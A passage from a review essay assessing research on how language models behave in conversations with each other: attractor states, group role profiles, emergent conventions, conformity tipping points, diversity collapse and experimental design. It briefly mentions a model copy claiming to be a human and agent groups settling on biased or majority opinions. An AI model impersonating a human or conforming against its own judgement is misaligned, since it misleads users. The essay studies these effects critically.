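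None of these accounts predicts which particular habit a model will show. Fish said he would not have guessed that Opus 4's conversations would move so overwhelmingly toward spiritual bliss, and could suggest only that this bias happened to be slightly stronger than the others. Comparing Claude versions doesn't identify the cause because, as Bowman noted, they differ in their pre-training, their fine-tuning data and the weight given to each part of that data. To isolate the cause, a developer would have to train two versions of a model that differ in only one part of their training and test both in the same conversations.

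## The view that the behaviour comes from the group

The opposing view is that the conversation itself causes the behaviour. Models divide up work, agree, settle on shared habits and pick up shared prejudices because they respond to one another, so these patterns will not appear when each model is tested alone. Researchers call such patterns emergent.

A model studied "alone" may have nobody to answer, or it may be given a description or transcript of a group. Much of the dispute depends on which of these a researcher means. Even without a test, it is nearly certain that models behave differently in a group than with nobody to answer. It would be more surprising if a model's responses to social situations, measured one at a time, failed to predict what the group does.

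### Seven models and no assigned roles

El Kandoussi's group chat is the most direct attempt to show emergence in conversation. The seven working models, from four developers, were three versions of Meta's Llama, two open-weight models from OpenAI, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3. All are well behind the best models of late 2026. The two-line prompt gave them nicknames such as Agent-A but no roles. Each model wrote about 11 messages per run, and the coders looked for six behaviours.

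| Label | What earns it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Small talk | Fewer than 15 words and no content | "Got it." |
| Meta-commentary | A remark on the conversation | Kimi declares the thread closed |
| Leading | A task for another agent, by name | Maverick, a Llama model, tells Agent-C to finish the payment system by Thursday |
| Technical detail | At least two specific technologies | Qwen lists a database, a map service and a payment service |
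| Agreement | Another agent's name plus an expression of agreement | Maverick agrees with Agent-A about setting priorities |
| Compensation | A reference to the failed member | Scout, another Llama model, thanks Agent-G for news of the shutdown |

A model's profile is the share of its messages with each of the first five labels. All five shares differed significantly between the models, most clearly for small talk and least clearly for meta-commentary.

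To compare two profiles, El Kandoussi uses cosine similarity. It treats each profile as an arrow in five dimensions and takes the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + … + *a*₅*b*₅) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Here |*a*| is the length of the arrow, which is the square root of the sum of its squared shares. The result ranges from 0, when two profiles have no label in common, to 1, when the labels appear in the same proportions in both.

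Suppose one model has shares of 0.6, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, in the order of the table, and another has 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1. The first does a lot of organising and chatting, and the second mostly talks about software. The products of the matching shares add up to 0.06 + 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.14 + 0.04 = 0.29. The lengths of the two vectors are √0.66 ≈ 0.81 and √0.56 ≈ 0.75, so the similarity is 0.29 / (0.81 × 0.75), or about 0.48.

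The average was 0.56 in the mixed groups (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.65) and 0.85 in groups of eight copies of Llama 3.3 70B (0.80 to 0.89). El Kandoussi calls this the strongest result of the study. It held when a label needed only one coder's vote, and also when Kimi, which often failed to respond, was left out.

The greater variety of profiles in mixed groups than in groups of copies is weak evidence for the group view, because it would also appear if each model simply brought its own habits to the chat. The comparison also used copies of only one model, and eight copies of Kimi might have differed from one another more or less than eight copies of Llama. The groups of copies also had no failed member to talk about.

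Cosine similarity doesn't reflect overall frequency, so a model that does everything a tenth as often as another has a similarity of 1 to it. The measure also rises when one behaviour dominates every profile. If both models in the invented example put technical detail in 90% of their messages and the other four shares stayed the same, their similarity would rise from 0.48 to 0.86, about the level of the Llama copies, although the first model would still make small talk six times as often as the second.

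### Taking the prompt away

The runs with a reduced prompt are better evidence, because here the mix of models stayed the same.

| Condition | Runs | Profile similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed group, two-line prompt | 21 | 0.56 |
| Without the list of peers (K1) | 15 | 0.56 |
| Without the model's own nickname (K2) | 15 | 0.68 |
| Empty system prompt (K3) | 15 | 0.89 |
| Copies of Llama 3.3 70B, two-line prompt | 21 | 0.85 |

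Removing the list of peers made no difference. The rise to 0.68 without a nickname could easily be chance (*p* = 0.395). With both lines removed, seven different models had profiles as similar as those of copies. El Kandoussi concludes that varied behaviour needs both different models and a minimal social setting. This counts against a simple version of the view that each model has fixed habits, since removing two lines of text eliminated most of the differences between the models.

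The rise in similarity may also come from how messages are labelled. A message counts as leading or agreement only if it names another agent, and a model with an empty prompt has less reason to name anyone. If those labels became rare and technical detail remained, the similarity would rise as in the arithmetic above, even if the models had not become more alike in any other respect. A similar shift occurred when real model names replaced the nicknames, as technical detail rose in every profile while leading and agreement fell. Comparing each label's share, instead of one similarity figure, would show whether this also happened with the empty prompt.

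### The member that never answered

Nobody told the groups what to do about the eighth model, a version of DeepSeek R1 that produced an error notice on every turn. Across nine of the twelve conditions, El Kandoussi counted 166 messages that responded to its failure. The count excludes messages that merely listed every agent. The coders had mistaken these for concern about the missing model until a human check revealed the error.

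In the standard condition, 13 messages responded to a model's absence. They came from 6 of the 21 runs, and nobody reacted in the other 15. Eight of the messages noted the absence, in two the sender took over the missing model's work, and in three the sender gave that work to another model. El Kandoussi suggests that such groups have a degree of built-in fault tolerance, but only five messages in 21 runs dealt with the missing model's work, which is weak evidence for that.

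The three conditions without any reaction were the copies, the isolated models and the empty prompt. The first two could not have produced one, since the copies had no failed member and the isolated models had no group. The order of speaking does seem to matter. When El Kandoussi shuffled it, reactions rose from 0.6 to 3.5 per run. A model that thanks Agent-G for the information may also just be answering the last thing it read.

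### What isolation can prove

El Kandoussi also had each model work on the project alone. Only 4.2% of the messages had any of the five labels, compared with 64.3% in the standard groups, and four of the labels disappeared. El Kandoussi takes this as confirmation that the profiles come from interaction and are not defaults of the models.

The definitions make most of this result inevitable. A model working alone has no colleague to assign a task to or agree with, no conversation to comment on, and little reason to write "Got it". The absence of these behaviours therefore does not prove that they emerge from the group.

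Technical detail is different, because anyone can name two technologies without an audience. Its share fell from 39% in groups to 4% in isolation. This large drop is the part of the isolation result that supports the group view. Some of the drop may reflect repetition in groups, since once one speaker has proposed a database and a payment service, six others can mention them again. Counting only the first mention of each technology would separate new detail from repeated mentions.

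A fairer control would give the lone model other speakers to address. A tester could take a transcript from a different group, cut it after the fifth round, and give the same text to each of the seven models as if that model were a participant. Each model would write the next message many times with new random seeds, and the coders would label these replies as usual. The model could greet the other speakers, agree with them or give them orders, but nothing it wrote would influence them. If the seven profiles differ as much as in live chats, the habits belong to the individual models, and other speakers' messages are enough to elicit them. If the profiles differ only in live groups, feedback between speakers must be causing the difference.

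The transcript has to come from a different conversation. These models have no memory beyond the text they receive, so replaying a group's own conversation to one of its members would reproduce the live condition.

When a behaviour doesn't need an addressee, it is fair to compare how models behave alone and in groups. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) compares moral judgements that models made alone with those they made in pairs and groups of three. In groups, the models were more likely to endorse harming one person to save many (a coefficient of 2.12 in an ordinal regression, with a standard error of 0.29). A lone model can also make such judgements, so the change can't result from defining the behaviour as something that requires a group. Several models departed from the general pattern, however, which suggests that being in a group does not affect every model in the same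 way.

### Conventions that nobody chose

Conventions are a natural place to look for emergence because a convention is a property of a population. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a model play a naming game. In each interaction, the software picked two agents at random, and each chose a letter from a list of ten without seeing the other's choice. Each agent gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent's prompt contained the results of its last five interactions and mentioned one other player, but not a population.

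With three of the four models tested, all the agents were using the same letter within 15 population rounds, while Llama 2 took longer. Populations of 200 agents also reached consensus, as did populations choosing from 26 letters.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the models organised themselves. They described the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what it resembled. Most models recognised a coordination game and identified repeating a successful choice as the right strategy, though fewer predicted that everyone would converge. The agents might therefore be reproducing results from their training data. Barrie and Törnberg add that the game's rule for keeping a matched word favours agreement in any case.

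*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) points out that every model asked about the game described it as having one opponent. Sticking with the first successful letter works well in a two-player game, but in a population it would prevent consensus, because different pairs succeed with different letters. This is a fair answer to the claim that the models simply executed a known strategy. Consensus is still rather weak evidence of anything special about language models, since much simpler programs also reach it in this game.

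Llama 3.1 agents with no memory, choosing between Q and M, picked M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is no detectable preference. Yet populations of Llama 3.1 agents favoured M. Flint Ashery and colleagues traced this bias by following the first few interactions. The share choosing M rose from 48.7% in the second interaction to 56.3% in the third.

The explanation lies in how the model responds to its history. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 84.8% of the time. With the letters swapped, it made the corresponding choice, Q, only 45.1% of the time. So the model did have a preference, but only in response to histories that arise during play, which a test with an empty memory does not include.

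In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) followed this up with pairs of words that are sensitive to social bias. They recorded a model's probability of choosing each word for every possible memory in a table, then used the table to simulate populations without calling the model again. The simulations closely matched live runs and made it possible to study very large groups.

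Interaction sometimes amplified the individual preference, sometimes created a preference where none had existed, and sometimes reversed it. For the pair "her" and "his", the four models had nearly identical individual tendencies, but populations of Qwen and Phi settled on "her" and populations of GPT-4o and Llama on "his". A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". For Qwen and the pair "Black" and "White", the outcome was partly random until the population reached about 10,000.

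This is the best evidence for the group view. A tester who asked one Llama agent for its preference, or watched only two agents play, would predict the wrong word. But the table that reproduces the group's behaviour came from questioning one model, one memory at a time. The outcome therefore depends on both the situations that arose in the group and the model's responses to them.

### Predicting a group from one member

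Opinions can behave the same way. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions, using groups of 50 copies of a model. At each step, the software picked an agent, told it what all the others currently supported, and asked which opinion it supported. The agents exchanged no arguments and had no memory.

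Let *m* be the share of the group that holds the first opinion minus the share that holds the second. For almost all models and opinions, the probability that an agent chooses the first was close to

*P*(*m*) = ½ [1 + tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*))]

where tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. The number *β* measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and *h* measures its own preference. A large group comes to rest where *m* = tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*)), and this equation can have more than one stable solution.

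In an invented model with *β* = 2 and *h* = 0.1, an agent in an evenly split group picks the first opinion 60% of the time. A large group that starts evenly split drifts to the first opinion until nearly everyone holds it. But if 95% hold the second opinion at the start, that share settles at about 96%, even though every member prefers the first. With *h* = 0.3, an agent in an evenly split group picks the first opinion 77% of the time, and the second opinion loses its majority wherever the group starts.

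Real models behaved much like this. When copies of Gemma 3 27B started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they moved to the first. When 90% started with the second, virtually every run ended there. With renewable energy against fossil fuels, however, the groups always ended up favouring renewables. For more than 60% of the opinion pairs, a large enough starting majority could keep Gemma groups at an opinion they would have left after an even split, compared with about 60% for Gemini and 30% for ChatGPT.

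A temporary intervention can also have a lasting effect on a trapped group. When De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents with fixed opinions to a group of 50, the group switched sides on the gender question and did not switch back after those agents left. In the naming game, committed agents could also overturn an established letter. Flint Ashery and colleagues found that this required anywhere from 2% of the population with Llama 3 to 67% with Llama 2. Only a group can have a tipping point, yet De Marzo and colleagues predicted their tipping points from *β* and *h*, which they had measured on single responses.

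In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) examine how much of the situation such a measurement has to include. Their agents were copies of the small model Mistral 7B on simulated social networks of 1,000 accounts. Each agent was told how many of the accounts it followed had shared a political post, and decided whether to share it too. Baumann and Starnini asked a single agent the same question 200 times for each combination of post, number of accounts followed and number of those accounts that had shared it.

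Whether an agent shared a post depended on how many accounts it followed, as well as on the fraction of them that had shared it. An agent shared a post at most 1% of the time when 2 of the 10 accounts it followed had shared it, but between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. A simulation that used the full table of responses closely reproduced how far posts spread in populations of real models. It made large errors when it instead used an average that ignored the number of accounts followed. On a sparse network, for example, it missed a cascade in which a post about gun rights spread from under 2% of the agents to 73%.

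This is the fairer control that the isolation series lacks, because it tests one agent with the social situation in its prompt. Where researchers have used it, they could predict the group's behaviour from that of its members. Baumann and Starnini say they expected this, because their agents have no memory and decide only from the prompt. The same reasoning applies in principle to a debate of 20 turns. In practice, a letter game with a short memory has few enough possible histories to list, but a debate has too many possible transcripts for anyone to tabulate a model's response to each. For long conversations, running the group may be the only way to find out what it does, even if its behaviour consists only of each model's responses to text.

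### Do groups make models more alike?

Research on open discussion often reports that speakers converge. Reza paired two copies of Llama 3.2 3B in 362 debates, one as an evidence-driven analyst and the other as a values-focused ethicist, with a neutral moderator. The final stances had an average cosine similarity of 0.880 after three rounds and 0.892 after seven. This is similarity between text embeddings, not between behaviour profiles. Reza interprets the figures as evidence of a robust tendency to seek consensus.

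The figures need a baseline, because two texts on the same topic by the same model are already similar. The case studies give an idea of how similar. In a debate on abolishing American airport security, agreement was 0.715 after the first round and later reached 1.000. A debate about film critics, which Reza presents as a failure where the speakers' stances diverged, still ended at 0.770. Four more rounds added only 0.012 to the average, with a standard deviation of about 0.08 between debates. To show that talking caused the agreement, one would need the same comparison for stances written by two models that had not talked to each other.

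Reza's second experiment comes closer to isolating the group's effect. Two copies of GPT-OSS-20B played contrarians in debates on 100 topics, with either a neutral moderator or one instructed to build consensus. Many debates with the neutral moderator ended with agreement scores between 0.3 and 0.7, while most with the consensus builder ended between 0.8 and 0.95. The debaters' self-reported confidence stayed at about 0.78 in both conditions. Changing the moderator altered the outcome for the two debaters, although the consensus builder had been instructed to produce this change.

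Agreement may be welcome in a debate, but it is a drawback in brainstorming. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had groups discuss a research area and then write one proposal. Most groups consisted of three copies of DeepSeek-V3, and each type of group held 50 sessions on each of 20 topics. They measured the diversity of the proposals with the Vendi score, an effective number of distinct ideas. It equals 1 if all proposals are the same and *n* if all *n* are unrelated. To calculate it, one divides the table of similarities between the proposals by *n*, takes the eigenvalues *λ* of the result, and computes exp(−Σ *λ* log *λ*).

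Groups of agents playing first-year doctoral students scored 8.08, and groups playing experts from different fields scored 4.65. The same model played every part, so the makeup of the group had a large effect. Chen and colleagues blame a combination of expertise and hierarchy. They found phrases of deference at the start of replies in about 61% of the sessions with a leader, and phrases of disagreement in fewer than 1%.

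Several of Chen and colleagues' own results don't fit that account well. Groups with an explicit leader had the second-highest score of the five types, at 6.93. The score also mixes differences within a topic with differences between topics, and within topics the gap between students and experts from different fields is smaller, at 2.76 against 2.20. In discussions without a leader, senior roles produced slightly more diversity than junior ones. Chen and colleagues recommend that agents first write down ideas without seeing anyone else's, but for senior researchers this reduced the within-topic score from 3.13 to 2.67, with a drop in all 20 topics.

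Chen and colleagues report that diversity per agent falls from 1.03 in groups of three to 0.47 in groups of seven, but this is partly because they divide the diversity score by the number of agents. Each session yields one proposal, so they compare 50 proposals per topic whatever the group size. The undivided score rose from 3.09 to 3.32, which means the larger groups produced slightly more varied proposals. Had it stayed at 3.09, dividing by seven would still have lowered diversity per agent to 0.44.

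Using different models in one group helped in some cases. Expert groups made up of DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 34% higher than groups of DeepSeek copies, though the mixed groups covered only five of the topics. For student groups, mixing models brought no gain on those five topics, but across all 20 the score rose from 2.76 to 3.40. The data show that the same model gives more or less varied output in different groups, but because the main comparisons are between one kind of group and another, they don't show that conversation in general makes ideas collapse.

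Another approach looks for coordination directly in the record of a group. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, had ten GPT-4.1 agents guess numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate, and after each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten corrected their guesses the same way, the total would swing from one side of the target to the other, so they had to behave differently.

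One of Riedl's tests measures how well the group's current error predicts the group's next error, then compares this with the sum of how well each member's guesses predict it. If the group's error predicts more than that sum, this suggests that some information exists only in the combination of guesses. Riedl then repeats the test on data altered in two ways. Shuffling the agents' identities removes any stable division of roles, and shifting each agent's guesses in time keeps that agent's own pattern but removes its coordination with the others.

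Groups with plain instructions had strong joint patterns over time but little coordinated alignment. When Riedl gave each agent a personality and a background, the agents developed stable differences. Their guesses complemented each other in pursuit of the target only when the prompt also told them to think about what the others might do. All ten agents in these groups were copies of one model, and a change in the instructions made them act something like a team.

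## The view that the opening message and the set-up produce the result

A third view is based on cases like Riedl's, where new instructions changed the outcome. The tester chooses the opening message, the system prompt, the message format, the number of turns and the order of speakers. On this view, those choices account for much of what testers report as tendencies of models or groups.

This explanation has a limit, because different endings from the same opening must come from the models. But the opening can determine which differences appear. A model that drifts into mysticism when invited to talk freely might be indistinguishable from the others after a question about tax law, and a tester who only invites free talk would not discover this.

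### Repeating a prompt tests chance, not wording

Researchers often check a result by rerunning the same conversation with a new random seed, as Ko and Geiping did. This shows how much the result varies by chance, but not whether a different opening would have changed it. Ko and Geiping wrote only one neutral opening per topic, so in their data the wording changes whenever the topic does.

*The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands models recommend, makes the same distinction. Repeating a query averages out random variation from sampling, but measuring the effect of wording requires a sample of different prompts. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures both. Each model answers a question with one wording and 10 random seeds, then with 30 wordings at temperature 0, a setting that removes nearly all the randomness. The spread of answers measures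 chance in the first set and sensitivity to wording in the second.

Anthropic did vary the wording of its instruction, but every version invited the models to do as they liked.

### Five ways to say "talk about anything"

A researcher who posts as aryaj tried five openings on many models in *models have some pretty funny attractor states*. Two copies of a model talked for 30 turns, each with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant". The openings included "You have complete freedom to discuss whatever you want" and "No constraints. What would you like to explore?"

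Conversations between copies of most of the leading models ended in a recognisable way, roughly the same from all five openings. GPT-5.2 ended up designing systems. In one conversation, two copies revised a "Growth Contract" through several versions and asked each other for details of a job, though neither had one. Grok 4.1 Fast ended up producing incoherent text about god-quarks and hyper-big-bangs. Claude Opus 4.5 examined its own honesty, then looked for ways to stop. OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had no clear ending. Its conversations covered varied topics, and some got stuck in farewells.

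The five openings are nearly paraphrases of one another. A reader called their tone "vaguely hippie-ish", which might encourage spiritual endings, and proposed a clinical alternative telling the models they were in a test of what they generate in a loop. In reply, aryaj admitted being slightly worried about this, and expected the endings to be somewhat sensitive to prompts "but not by a lot".

The results agree across these five openings, so they can't be due to a quirk of one phrase. But they are weak evidence of what the same models would do after, for example, a question on school meals. The results for OLMo also list only five conversations per version of the model, apparently one per opening. With one run each, a difference between two openings could be due to chance.

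OLMo received the same five invitations and developed no signature, so the openings don't produce one in every model.

### Changing more than the wording

aryaj also changed the set-up in larger ways.

| Change | Model | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Opening about climbing | GPT-5.2 | After the mutual offers of advice, one-line remarks about gym grades, repeated back and forth |
| One copy plays a user | Grok 4.1 Fast | Help with a spreadsheet, then fantasy football, a video game and beer, largely in capitals |
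| One copy plays a user | Claude Opus 4.5 | A long goodbye in which the "user" closes the laptop |
| System prompt forbids frameworks, code and versions | GPT-5.2 | Ordinary talk, then a branching decision system by turn 22 |
| The same prohibition and an opening about climbing | GPT-5.2 | Detailed talk about climbing technique |

The fourth row is the best evidence here against the set-up view, because GPT-5.2 went back to building systems despite a long list of instructions not to. But the list itself may have contributed, because it names many such things, including protocols, decision trees and audit logs, and those words stayed in the model's context at every turn. Giving Claude and Grok the same prohibition would test this. If they also produced decision trees, the prompt would be the more likely cause.

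The last row suggests the opposite, since a subject and a prohibition together were enough to keep GPT-5.2 on climbing, with roughly similar results in three runs. The post still finds the usual pattern in these conversations, in the precise chains of cause and effect with which the copies analysed a slipping foot. This stretches the category of engineering a good deal, because if it includes both writing protocols and discussing toe placement, it is hard to say what it excludes. One reader showed the climbing talk to a friend who knows the sport, who thought it sounded like people who had read a lot about climbing but never done it, a description that would fit almost any language model.

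A more useful comparison changes the model and keeps the set-up the same. The Allen Institute publishes checkpoints of OLMo, which are copies saved during training, and aryaj ran the same five openings on several of them. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, the copies mostly exchanged polite assistant phrases. At one checkpoint, all five conversations ended in word-for-word repetition. The next stage, direct preference optimisation, trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. After that stage, the conversations included programming tutorials and a fantasy story with a developing plot. Early in the reinforcement learning that followed, the copies discussed physics and vampire squid. By step 2,300, four of the five conversations had shrunk to short messages about listening and waiting.

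The openings were the same throughout, so they can't explain these changes. The stages of OLMo's training are known, so this is close to the experiment that the comparisons between Claude versions lacked. But with only five conversations per checkpoint, a result of four out of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%, so the data can show an abrupt change between stages but hardly a gradual one.

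### A doubtful system prompt and a stray label

A reader of the published transcripts objected that the copies of Opus 4.5 seemed to know from the start that two AI instances were talking, which the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" would not have told them. The reader suspected that another system prompt, present in the code but supposedly switched off, had been active in these runs.

The reply in the comments doesn't address this point, but it contains a hint that the reader was right. When aryaj pasted one conversation into a new session and questioned the model, its answer included the phrase "the setup described it as a conversation between two AI instances". A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence. But if the suspicion is correct, Opus 4.5 had a different set-up from the other models, and such a prompt would encourage its characteristic self-reflection.

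The other problem concerned a conversation in which one copy claimed to be a human facilitator. Its message began with the speaker label "Human", followed by a note that the conversation had finished. The reader believed that Anthropic's chat format uses this label to mark the user's turn. On that reading, the model had just read the word "complete" and continued the document with the next speaker's turn. The other copy then asked a question, but the 30-turn limit ended the conversation, so a slip near the end looked like where the conversation had been heading. aryaj had seen a copy claim to be human only once and accepted that the label might explain it.

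Mistakes with system prompts are easy to make. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026), twelve models each held ten conversations with a simulated user and were supposed to receive the same system prompt, apart from the names. The software sent Olmo Think's prompt under a message role that the model's chat template discarded, so the model ran under the template's default prompt instead. The researchers noticed and reported this, but someone reading only the transcripts would probably have attributed any difference to the model. Testers can catch such errors by saving the exact text that each model receives.

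### Endings that follow what went in

In *Mapping LLM attractor states*, Bricknell (2026) looked for attractors in DeepSeek V3 using far more varied inputs, the 1,000 longest conversations from a public collection of chats between people and language models. After each conversation, Bricknell asked DeepSeek which part of it felt "most alive right now". Bricknell then turned the answers into embeddings, and four methods of counting clusters all gave a count of five.

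The clusters depended heavily on the content of the input. About a fifth of the conversations bordered on pornography, and they produced a cluster of "sensual / embodied" answers. Bricknell then trained a simple classifier on half the conversations to predict the cluster from the input alone. On the other half it achieved a kappa of 0.505. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance,

κ = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

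where *p* is the share of correct predictions and *c* the share expected by guessing. With five equally common clusters, guessing would be right 20% of the time, and a kappa of 0.505 would mean about 60% correct. The conversation that went in therefore predicts much of the "state" that came out, without any information about the model.

One reader objected that the final question strongly influenced the results, and suggested asking the model to describe its "current processing state" instead. If the clusters then disappeared, they would be a product of the chat and question together, not a trait of DeepSeek. The test also isn't a conversation between models, since DeepSeek wrote only one reply to each finished chat. Still, Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no sensual cluster when Bricknell repeated the procedure, perhaps because it has stronger restrictions on explicit content. The effect of a pornographic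 input therefore depended on which model received it.

Readers of the aryaj post reported something similar with GPT-4o. One used the same set-up and got page after page of bullet points on consulting stakeholders about AI in schools. Another ran about 30 self-conversations from slightly different open-ended prompts, and most ended by repeating bullet points about some technology. But when GPT-4o talked to a mystical character of the kind users call a spiral persona, both speakers' messages ended up featuring breath, stillness and alchemical symbols. The GPT-4o side had no persona description and could not see its partner's. These are informal reports, but they illustrate why sensitivity to the opening doesn't refute the idea of attractors, because a system can have several and the starting point can determine which one it reaches. A study with a single kind of opening will find one of them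 and may describe it as the model's only tendency.

Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, used the widest range of openings for actual exchanges. They took ten sentences each from Wikipedia, news articles, scientific papers, novels and a list written by GPT-4o. From each sentence, Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 13B wrote 25 messages apiece. Both were base models, which are not trained as assistants, and there was no system prompt. Each model received only the other's latest message.

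By a manual count, 35 of the 50 conversations ended in a repetitive loop. One began with train stations at night, moved to coffee shops, and became a list of local businesses that the speaker liked to visit. The other 15 never settled into one, and some jumped to computer code or lists of numbers. Loops occurred with openings from every source, so they don't require an invitation to talk freely, or even an assistant character.

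Maiti and colleagues conclude that convergence occurs whatever the source of the opening, but this is true only in that every source produced some loops. They don't report the rate for each source, and with ten sentences per source, even a difference between five loops and nine could be chance. Since they ran each sentence only once, we can't tell whether the 15 exceptions occurred because of their openings or by chance. The set-up also makes loops easy. A model that sees only the last message can't detect that the conversation is repeating itself. The software also cut every message off after 50 tokens (about 40 words), often in mid-sentence, and a model given an unfinished list will naturally continue it.

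### Crossing models with openings

To separate these influences, a tester needs a crossed design, in which every model starts from every opening several times. An example with invented numbers could compare two models and two openings by the share of runs that reach the subject of consciousness.

| | Opening X | Opening Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 80% | 10% | 45% |
| Model 2 | 40% | 30% | 35% |
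| Average | 60% | 20% | 40% |

Suppose model 1 reaches a subject twice as often as model 2 after opening message X, but only a third as often after opening message Y. Someone who tests only with X will rank the models in the opposite order from someone who tests only with Y. Neither can discover the problem by running more conversations from the same opening message, because that would only make the estimate for that message more precise.

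The usual way to split up such results is

*y* = *μ* + *a* + *b* + (*ab*) + *e*

Here *y* is the result of one run, *μ* the overall average, *a* the model's average effect, *b* the opening's average effect, (*ab*) their interaction, and *e* chance. In the example, *μ* is 40%. Model 1 adds 5 points and opening X adds 20, which predicts 65%. The actual figure is 80%, so the interaction adds another 15. For each of the other three figures, the same calculation is also too high or too low by 15 points.

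Each run either reaches the subject or doesn't, so the variance of a single result is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Squaring the effects gives 0.0025 (1% of the total) for the model, 0.04 (17%) for the opening and 0.0225 (9%) for the interaction, which leaves 0.175 (73%) for chance. A study that used only opening X would show a gap of 40 points between the models, although the average difference between them accounts for only 1% of the variation. With 20 runs in each of the four cells, the tester would probably notice that the gap depends on the opening, since it changes by 60 points from X to Y and the standard error of that change is about 19.

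Subtracting an average for each topic, as Ko and Geiping do, doesn't solve this. In the example, subtracting 60 from the figures for X and 20 from those for Y leaves model 1 with +20 and −10, and model 2 with −20 and +10. This removes the average effect of the opening but not the reversal. In the formula, the subtraction removes *μ* and *b* and leaves *a* + (*ab*) + *e*, so it can't show that a model keeps its position from one opening to the next.

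In Ko and Geiping's data, the spread of each model's endpoints around their own centre mixes the interaction with chance, because the main design has one conversation per topic. Their repeats with three random seeds could separate the two, at least for the debates they repeated, if they published the distances as numbers.

Two large crossed experiments give real values for all four parts. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) asked models for unusual uses of a plastic bottle. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) used real questions from a website where people compare chatbots and estimated how much an average user would like each answer.

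| | Haase and colleagues | Fradkin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models × prompts × repeats | 12 × 10 × 100 | 9 × 497 × 5 |
| Prompts | One task, ten versions | Questions on many topics |
| Score | Originality | Appeal to an average user |
| Model | 41% | 7% |
| Prompt | 36% | 44% |
| Interaction | 12% | 24% |
| Chance | 11% | 25% |

Both experiments scored single answers, not conversations, and they used different models and scores as well as different prompts. When all the prompts concerned a plastic bottle, the average difference between models was over three times as large as the interaction between model and prompt, whereas across varied questions the interaction was about three times as large as the average difference. This would be expected if model rankings carry over well between versions of one task but poorly between tasks. Five invitations to talk about anything are much more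 like the ten bottle prompts than the varied questions.

The share of a model's behaviour that comes from the prompt also depends on what one measures. When Haase and colleagues counted the ideas in each answer instead of rating their originality, the prompt's share fell to 4% and the share due to chance rose to 34%.

Haase and colleagues warn against the "fixed-effect fallacy", which means treating a few sampled prompts or answers as if they were the whole population. They make a version of this mistake in their own margins of error. They give the prompt's share as 35.8 to 37.1%, which they calculated by resampling answers within each combination of model and prompt. That range reflects how much the share might vary with different answers, but not with a different set of ten prompts. Fradkin and colleagues had nearly 50 times as many prompts and resampled those, and their range was wider,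 at 37 to 50%.

Suppose a tester can run each model 100 times, and each model's rate varies between openings by 15 points in its own way, beyond any shift that all models share. If chance is as large as in the example with X and Y, the standard error of the difference between two models is 22 points with one opening repeated 100 times, 11 points with five openings repeated 20 times each, and 7 points with 50 openings repeated twice each. The tester with one opening would calculate a standard error of only 6 points, because runs from the same opening differ only by chance. It is therefore better to use more openings than to repeat the same ones, as long as each has at least two runs so that the tester can tell the interaction from chance.

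Using more openings helps only because the opening can vary within a single design. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that averaging doesn't shrink the effect of anything held fixed across the whole design, such as the temperature or the scoring method. To measure that effect, the tester has to run the alternatives and report how much the result changes. The same applies to the turn limit and the message format.

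### Turns after the goodbye

Many conversations are over before the test ends. In one type of conversation in the aryaj study, between 30 and 50% of the turns were goodbyes. Two copies of Opus 4.5 agreed that their conversation had reached its natural end, then sent each other blank messages until one wrote that exchanging silence was just another loop.

This matters most when a study measures the last message. Suppose two models discuss different subjects for 18 turns and then say goodbye for 12. Their messages are nearly the same at turn 30, although they were very different at turn 18. The turn limit has created a similarity between the models. It can also create differences, if one model says goodbye in emoji and the other in verse.

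The software can stop a conversation that has reached a close. In *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026), a separate model reads the most recent turns and stops the run when it finds thanks or a farewell. But early stopping makes runs unequal in length, and longer runs have more time to drift. To compare runs fairly, researchers would need to look at all of them at the same turn as well as at their ends.

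*The LLM Has Left The Chat* (2025) describes a method that would keep the runs equal in length. The system prompt tells the model that it may write a code word whenever it would prefer to switch to a new conversation, and that doing so will not affect the current one. A tester could record when each speaker first writes the word, let the run continue, and score the turns before and after separately. The instruction would need rewording for a test that counts talk about consciousness, because it says that the code word helps researchers understand the model's "experiences and preferences", which could prompt such talk.

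### Losing track of who is who

In long exchanges, a model sometimes takes on its partner's role. For example, a simulated customer may begin to offer advice. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) found that this began at turn 7.6 on average and became more likely as conversations went on. They tried reminding the models of their identities every few turns, but this disrupted the conversation.

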